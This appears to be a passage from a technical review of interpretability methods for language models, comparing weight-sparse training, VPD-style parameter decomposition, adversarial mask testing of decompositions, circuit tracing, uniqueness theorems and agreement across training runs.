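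Individual weights can show detail that a neuron's overall activity does not. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights include separate ones for numbers of one, two and three digits. A rule's score for a weight can depend heavily on how many tokens the rule can use. One weight in the string-closing circuit lowers the probability of a closing mark while a string is still open. The best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, because one token isn't enough to tell whether a string is open. A rule that could also use up to eight previous tokens scored 0.83.

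The results show when a weight matters but not what it computes. Removing one weight at a time can also fail to detect a weight's effect if another weight duplicates its function. Even in the sparse models, most weights failed the strictest test, though some of them may have a clear function that a short rule about nearby tokens can't express.

### Fixed axes or free directions

As in the 2-by-2 example, a preference for zeros favours parts that lie along the coordinate axes, whereas the rank-one limit in SPD and VPD favours no particular direction. Weight-sparse training therefore pushes the model to align its concepts with neurons and channels. Gao and colleagues chose a form of normalisation that keeps empty channels at zero.

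A sparse model is trained under this preference, so the preference can't be wrong about it in the way it could be about a dense model. However, the explanation applies to a newly trained model rather than an existing one. A rank-one decomposition is applied to weights that weren't trained to be easy to decompose, and its parts may reflect the decomposition's training losses as well as the target model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim give this as a reason for working directly with a sparse model's weights.

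Neurons may be a better set of axes for dense models than researchers once assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that the neurons of ordinary language models give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. However, weight-sparse training also requires concepts to line up with the channels of the residual stream, which this finding does not address.

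Weight-sparse training has no frequency penalty or equivalent. Each nonzero weight counts once toward the limit, whether the model needs it on every token or on one in a million. The limit can even favor the kind of sharing that VPD's penalty discourages. For example, if two circuits each read from a different channel and write to the same third channel, they need four weights with separate neurons but only three with a shared neuron. Gao and colleagues found nodes with several functions, especially in circuits for harder tasks, though they don't attribute them to this effect.

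Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, combine the two preferences and apply them to finished dense models. Their method approximates a weight matrix W by a product AB, in which both A and B consist largely of zeros. Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, forms a rank-one part that reads a few coordinates and writes a few. In GPT-2 small, a part of a neuron matrix that reads ten coordinates and writes 20 has 30 edges, whereas an ordinary rank-one part has 3,840. The method chooses A and B to minimise the average of

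‖hW − hAB‖²

over a sample of activations h, with a fixed limit on the number of non-zero entries.

The researchers replaced single matrices in models of up to 27 billion weights. At equal accuracy, their circuits needed fewer edges than those from transcoders or a modified VPD, and the fitting used less than 1% as much text. They modified VPD because the standard version was not accurate enough for the comparison. They also replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices of GPT-2 small at once, but errors built up from layer to layer, so they retrained the non-zero entries to predict text. This retraining makes the result less a description of the original weights and more a new model.

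Comparing circuits by their number of edges again favours the method that limits edges. Yan and colleagues choose a circuit by ranking the parts by a gradient-based estimate of their effect on the task. This is less likely to select a combination that works by chance than a search over which parts to switch on or off, but they still test the circuit by replacing every part outside it with that part's average value.

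## What the methods guarantee and what they leave open

Some claims about a decomposition hold by construction, however badly training goes. Training only pushes towards others, so they hold approximately, and mainly on text like the training text. A few have neither a proof nor much evidence behind them. For VPD, the claims sort as follows:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Each subcomponent has rank one | true by construction |
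| The parts add up to the original weights | true by construction, counting the remainder |
| Few parts matter at any one position | trained for |
| The other parts are removable in any combination | trained for |
| Each part has a single purpose | trained for |
| No other decomposition would do as well | not established |
| The parts account for the whole computation | not established |
| A person can understand what they do together | not established |

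### What the exact sum is worth

VPD's parts add up exactly to the original weights because the remainder Δ is defined as whatever the subcomponents leave out. With Δ defined this way, even 3,000 random outer products would give an exact sum. Exactness is therefore informative only if Δ is small and the network works without it, and both depend on training. Neither SPD nor the APD method of Braun and colleagues has such a term, so their parts add up only approximately.

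In the decomposition of the 67-million-weight language model, the entries of Δ are typically about 0.0015 in size. The first 400 training steps of VPD are used only to shrink Δ. In tPD, by contrast, Vigouroux and Sharkey deliberately make Δ a high-rank catch-all, so the exact sum there guarantees very little about the visible parts.

The rank limit guarantees that a subcomponent reads one number from its input and writes along one direction, but it doesn't constrain what later layers do with the result.

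### How adversarial masks work

Removability is the most demanding of the trained properties. VPD takes its mask formula from SPD, m = g + (1 − g)·r, where g is the causal importance and the source r can be any number from 0 to 1. Ideally, the output stays the same for every combination of sources, across all subcomponents and positions at once.

Nobody can check every combination, so SPD draws the sources at random, which tests typical combinations but can miss the worst ones. Suppose 400 unneeded subcomponents each change an output score by 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards, so that together they change nothing. Random masks typically shift the score by about 0.06, because most of the effects still cancel. Keeping the 200 upward subcomponents and removing the rest shifts it by 2, about 35 times as much. The chance that a random draw even puts the masks of all 200 upward subcomponents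 above ½ and the other 200 below it is one in 2⁴⁰⁰.

The ratio between the worst shift and a typical one grows with the square root of the number of subcomponents. At a typical position, nearly 9,800 of the language model's live subcomponents are supposedly unnecessary. If their effects were all equal in size, as in the example, the worst combination would cause a shift about 170 times as large as a random combination would.

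VPD looks for damaging combinations by projected gradient ascent:

1. Run the masked model and measure the KL divergence of its output from the target model's.
2. Calculate how the divergence would change if each source rose slightly.
3. Move every source a little in the direction that increases the divergence.
4. Return any source that has left the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end, and repeat.

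In the example with 400 subcomponents, the upward ones would soon have sources of 1 and the downward ones would have sources of 0. VPD then trains the subcomponents and the importance predictor to reduce the damage under the masks it has found.

If each text had its own masks, the optimiser could exploit incidental features of that text. Bushnaq and colleagues want it to find systematic faults, where one choice of masks damages the output on many inputs. Ideally, a single set of sources would serve the whole dataset, but that would take too much compute. During training, they instead give each subcomponent a separate source at each of the 32,768 positions in a batch, about 1.3 billion sources in all, and keep these sources from one batch to the next while the text changes. The optimiser updates them three times per training step, so it has little time to adapt them to any one text.

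With this shortcut, training could steer the persistent sources into a region where they no longer reveal any damage. The loss would then be low even if other sources could still reveal some. Evaluation therefore starts with fresh sources on every batch, shares each subcomponent's source across all the texts in the batch, and allows more updates.

### How much attack the decomposition withstands

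The team ran this evaluation on 128 texts of 512 tokens, with attacks of increasing length:

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence from the target model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Random masks, applied to a random selection of the matrices, give a divergence of about 0.24. After 20 steps of attack, the model still generates text that makes some sense. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of roughly 8, assuming that the entropy of the target model's predictions is close to its loss. After 160 steps, the masked model does worse than this uniform model because it assigns very low probability to tokens that are likely under the target model. The attack does not change any subcomponent marked as fully needed.

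Bushnaq and colleagues state that the decomposition is not robust to attacks of 160 steps or more. They call their attack relatively primitive, so a better one might do the same damage in fewer steps. They also expect that better training could make the decomposition substantially more robust.

They also trained an otherwise identical control without the adversarial loss. The adversarial loss greatly improved the results for small sources, when the masks remove most of what the predictor marks as unneeded. Random masks rarely produce this case in training, because the average of thousands of random draws is almost always very close to ½. The control is evidence that adversarial training helps when unneeded parts are removed completely, which users will often want to do. However, it is only one run, and it doesn't show how much longer an attack the full method can withstand.

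### Circuits that predict correctly and are still incomplete

Adversarial masks made a large difference when the researchers traced circuits for single predictions. The language model predicts ">" after "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. To find the subcomponents responsible, they froze the decomposition and trained new causal importances for this prediction alone, with a penalty that favoured small circuits.

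A search that used the importances themselves as masks found a circuit of 14 subcomponents that predicted ">" correctly but failed completely under adversarial masks. When the search included random and adversarial masks, the circuit had 158 subcomponents.

The same happened with "The princess lost", after which the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The simple search found six subcomponents that raised this probability to 0.895, but adversarial masks reduced it to below 0.0005. Searching with random masks alone gave a circuit that failed just as badly. The adversarial search kept 150 subcomponents.

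A six-part circuit that outperforms the whole model should arouse suspicion. Its parts promote "her" but don't suppress the parts of the model that would predict something else. They don't need to when the search also removes those competing parts. Drori raises the same concern about pruned circuits in weight-sparse models.

Deletions from the intact model support the larger bracket circuit. Removing the circuit's layer 1 attention-output subcomponents from the target model at the last position lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from the 158-part circuit with everything else switched off left the probability at about 1, as if they were irrelevant. With adversarial masks on the other parts, it fell to 0.021. The deletion from the target model is better evidence than a score on the training loss because it doesn't depend on any choice of masks for the other parts.

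The small circuits still have some value. The six "princess" subcomponents also predict "her" after "The lady lost", and they correspond closely to the two strongest pathways in the 150-part circuit. A similar six-part circuit for "The prince lost" predicts "his" even on the princess prompt, which suggests that the model defaults to the male pronoun. These circuits show what is sufficient for a prediction, but they don't fully explain how the model makes it.

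The large circuits aren't complete either. A four-step attack lowers the probability of "her" from 0.586 in the target model to 0.443 in the 150-part circuit, and the probability of "his" after the prince prompt from 0.512 to 0.383 in the 160-part circuit. The researchers followed the main pathways and didn't try to explain every part. They also couldn't work out what one of the bracket circuit's attention-output subcomponents responds to. Even for a prompt of a few tokens, people are still far from understanding the computation.

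### Whether full robustness asks too much

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring robustness to every possible mask would rule out some decompositions they would intuitively consider valid. In many theoretical models of superposition, for example, a layer can contain more circuits than neurons, and idle circuits still add a little noise. This noise is harmless because the contributions are unrelated and largely cancel. But an unrestricted optimiser could remove only the idle circuits that push an output down, as in the example with 400 subcomponents, and this would change the output even if the decomposition had separated the circuits perfectly. To meet the full condition in such a model, the method would have to mark the idle circuits as needed, and the description would no longer be short.

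They reply that a decomposition is robust enough if the ablations someone is likely to perform are safe on the inputs that person cares about. Suppose a researcher wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology and removes some subcomponents needed only for biology. That choice is very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated text. If it did match on one text, the edited model would misbehave there and work as expected elsewhere. They concede that the idle circuits are slightly involved in the output, so a description without them is only mostly faithful, but they think the gain in brevity is usually worth it.

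This standard is reasonable for edits that a person chooses by reading what the subcomponents do, but less reassuring for edits that an optimiser chooses. In Goodfire's later German experiment, for example, gradient descent adjusted the strengths of up to 16 subcomponents. As such a search is allowed to adjust more subcomponents, it becomes more like an attack and more likely to find a combination for which the decomposition fails.

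Noise also seems unlikely to explain the worst figures in the attack test. Each subcomponent had the same source on all 128 texts, and noise that varies from text to text should mostly average out under such a mask. The batch has 65,536 positions and fewer than 10,000 subcomponents are alive, so the optimiser has limited ability to fit chance patterns. A divergence of 40 more likely reflects systematic faults in the decomposition, perhaps amplified from layer to layer.

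The practical standard also requires knowing which combinations of subcomponents people will use. One obvious use is to combine subcomponents that explain different inputs, but Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this. They suggest that future attacks target masks built from the subcomponents needed for other inputs in the batch. Such attacks would test this use more directly than a longer search over all masks.

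Another proposal is to replace the nearly yes-or-no causal importances with a graded cut-off. A reader could then choose between a short, rough list of parts and a longer, more accurate one. The graded cut-off would show how much each omission reduces accuracy, though it would not remove the interference.

### What it would take to prove uniqueness

Some decompositions have uniqueness theorems. In 1977, Joseph Kruskal proved one for three-dimensional tables of numbers. Suppose such a table is a sum of R terms, each the outer product of three vectors a, b and c. Apart from the order and scaling of the vectors, this is the only such sum if

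k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2

Here k_A is the largest k such that any k of the a vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others. k_B and k_C are defined the same way for the b and c vectors. The vectors need not be at right angles to each other.

A weight matrix has only two dimensions. If it is treated as a table with a third dimension of size one, k_C is 1, while k_A and k_B are at most R. The three add up to at most 2R + 1, so the condition always fails.

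If one could observe which part of the weights a network uses on each input, these matrices could be stacked into a table with a third dimension. In the pentagon network, with one feature on at a time, the write vectors would have k = 2 and the read vectors and importances k = 5 each. These add up to 12, exactly what the theorem requires for R = 5, so the five columns would be the only answer. But the network applies the same matrix to every input, so the matrices for individual inputs come from the decomposition itself, and training checks them only through the outputs they produce.

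Another theorem, by Emmanuel Candès and co-authors, concerns a matrix that is the sum of a low-rank matrix L and a sparse matrix S, most of whose entries are zero. One can recover both, with high probability, by minimising

(sum of the singular values of L) + λ·(sum of the absolute entries of S)

with a suitable weight λ, while keeping L + S equal to the given matrix. The rank of L must be low enough and its singular vectors must be spread over many coordinates, so that L does not itself look sparse. The non-zero entries of S must be few enough and in random places.

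In weight decomposition, thousands of rank-one parts usually add up to a matrix of high rank, and sparsity refers to how often the parts are needed, not how many of their entries are zero. tPD comes closest to the theorem's setting because it divides a matrix into a few visible parts and a catch-all. But nothing makes the catch-all sparse, so the theorem does not apply there either.

Even without a uniqueness theorem, a convention can make a factorisation unique. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, explain a method for estimating a low-rank map from activity in one brain region to activity in another. They write the map as UVᵀ and require V to have orthonormal columns. For a rank-one map, this fixes how the length is divided between u and v. At higher ranks, it also helps to select particular axes, although other axes would describe the same map equally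 well.

VPD replaces such a convention with a preference for parts that few inputs need. For the 2-by-2 identity matrix, this preference determines the decomposition for some data but not for others. Whether it does so in a real language model is an empirical question.

### Whether different runs agree

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition with five random seeds. For each vector in one run, they found the most similar vector in another and averaged these best cosine similarities:

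| What they compared | Average best match |
|---|---|
| VPD write vectors | 0.48 |
| VPD read vectors | 0.52 |
| VPD rank-one parts as wholes | 0.28 |
| VPD components after clustering | 0.32 |
| Per-layer transcoders, ordinary training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, ordinary training | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.35 |

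Before training, VPD's read and write vectors have an average best match of about 0.13, so training makes the runs much more alike but far from identical.

The 0.28 for whole parts exaggerates the mismatch, because the cosine similarity of two outer products is the similarity of their read vectors times the similarity of their write vectors, and 0.48 times 0.52 is only 0.25. Untrained parts score 0.012 on this measure. A transcoder latent also has a read and a write vector. If both matched at 0.81, their product would be about 0.65, which would be a fairer figure to compare with 0.28.

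Ordinary transcoders agree much better across seeds than VPD does. They are trained to reproduce each layer's activations, which leaves less freedom than reproducing only the final output. Transcoders trained on the final output agree slightly less well than VPD's vectors, so the training target seems to explain much of the gap. Agreement alone does not prove correctness, since a method could make the same mistake with every seed.

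Some disagreement between runs may be harmless, because VPD can split a rank-two mechanism along any pair of axes, and two runs may choose different pairs. But two random pairs of perpendicular axes in the same plane would still match at about 0.90 on average. To produce a figure near 0.5, the mechanisms would need a much higher rank, or the runs must have found different parts. Clustering should reassemble the split mechanisms, but it raised the agreement only from 0.28 to 0.32. This is weak evidence against harmless splitting, because the researchers did not tune the clustering carefully.

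An average of 0.48 could also arise in two very different ways. If 40% of the write vectors matched perfectly and the rest matched no better than before training, researchers could trust the parts that recur in every run and treat the others with caution. If every part matched moderately, there would be no group of parts that recurs in every run.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much importance to give these figures. Networks may learn well partly because many different weight settings work equally well, and the researchers suspect that many decompositions may be equally faithful too. If so, labeling a subcomponent "responds to opening brackets" would describe one valid way of dividing the weights, and another run might divide the same computation differently.

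### Whether mechanisms add up in the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues define linear parameter decomposition as writing a network's parameters as a sum of sparsely used vectors. This assumes that each mechanism has its own share of the weights, and that removing it means subtracting that share. A researcher who posts online as StefanHex calls this assumption weight linearity and considers it unusual.

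He compares it with a weaker requirement. Suppose a network has three mechanisms, A, B and C. The weaker requirement is that, for any selection of them, some set of weights would run just that selection. Weight linearity adds that these sets are related by simple addition:

θ_ABC = θ_AB + θ_C = θ_A + θ_B + θ_C

He worries about neurons that several mechanisms share. For example, a neuron might output ReLU(a + b − 1.5), where mechanism A supplies a and mechanism B always supplies b = 0.5. The neuron responds when a exceeds 1. Subtracting B's weights raises that threshold to 1.5, so A no longer works properly. Replacing 1.5 with 1 would give a working network with A alone, but subtracting B's weights does not make that change.

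He accepts that the assumption holds for the pentagon network and for the hand-built network with trigonometric curves, but finds these examples unsatisfying because each weight belongs to a single component, which makes the decomposition easy. He is unsure whether the assumption holds in real models, where one neuron is probably part of many mechanisms.

In an online discussion, a researcher who helped develop the methods defended weight linearity, the assumption that the weights of individual circuits add up to the weights of the whole network. He said it holds in his theoretical constructions for circuits in superposition, and that he had been unable to devise a general framework in which it doesn't. He also argued that although a space can contain more feature directions than dimensions, a network can't contain more independent circuits than weights. StefanHex agreed that such constructions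 favour weight linearity, but knew of no trained network that had been shown to work that way.

The defence shows that networks can compute in superposition and still satisfy the assumption. Failing to find a counterexample is weaker support, because gradient descent may find arrangements that nobody has thought of. VPD's exact sum also can't show whether the assumption is true, because the sum holds for any set of parts.

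The masked results are more informative. In the neuron example, removing B would change the output whenever A matters, so VPD would have to mark B as needed there too. If most mechanisms depended on one another like this, VPD would need a large share of its parts at every position or reproduce the output badly. It needs about 2% of the live parts, though it predicts text noticeably worse than the target when it keeps only those. This suggests that weight linearity is a useful approximation for this model. It is unclear how good the approximation is, because the failures under longer attacks could come from a wrong assumption or from imperfect training.

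### Short descriptions of weights and of computation

If the decomposition perfectly satisfied every property it is trained for, it would give a short list of the weights that matter for each prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this list is only a stand-in for what they want, a short description of the computation itself.

A rank-one part can be simple as a matrix and still start a complicated computation. It extracts one number from its input and can send it to 3,072 neurons. If these are ReLU neurons with different thresholds, their combined output can be a straight line or a curve with thousands of bends. The part has rank one in both cases and may be needed just as often in either, so the rank limit and the frequency penalty are only proxies for computational simplicity.

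The traced circuits have a related limitation. Each connection is a gradient-based estimate of how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a particular prompt. It doesn't specify how to compute the second subcomponent's value from the first's, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the circuit without running the model.

How hard it is to trace a subcomponent's inputs depends on which matrix it belongs to. It is fairly easy for the query, key and value matrices and for the matrix that feeds the neurons, because their subcomponents receive a sum of earlier outputs, apart from a normalisation step. It is much harder for the matrix that takes the neurons' outputs, because each neuron may respond to a mixture of everything that feeds it. The output matrix of an attention layer poses a similar problem.

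There is some reason to expect unrelated computations to interact little. If a model looks up where a landmark stands and also does arithmetic with months, any interaction between the two would cause errors, so training should keep them apart. A rough test scored pairs of subcomponents that feed the same neurons. A pair scored highly if both had large weights to the same neurons and were often important and strongly active at the same positions. In layer 0, quite a few pairs had high scores. Many of these belonged to the same clustered component or included one of a few subcomponents that interact with nearly all the others.

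This pattern would be easier to study than one in which everything interacts with everything else. But the score only detects opportunities for interaction and doesn't measure how much an interaction changes the model's output. The researchers describe the analysis as very preliminary.
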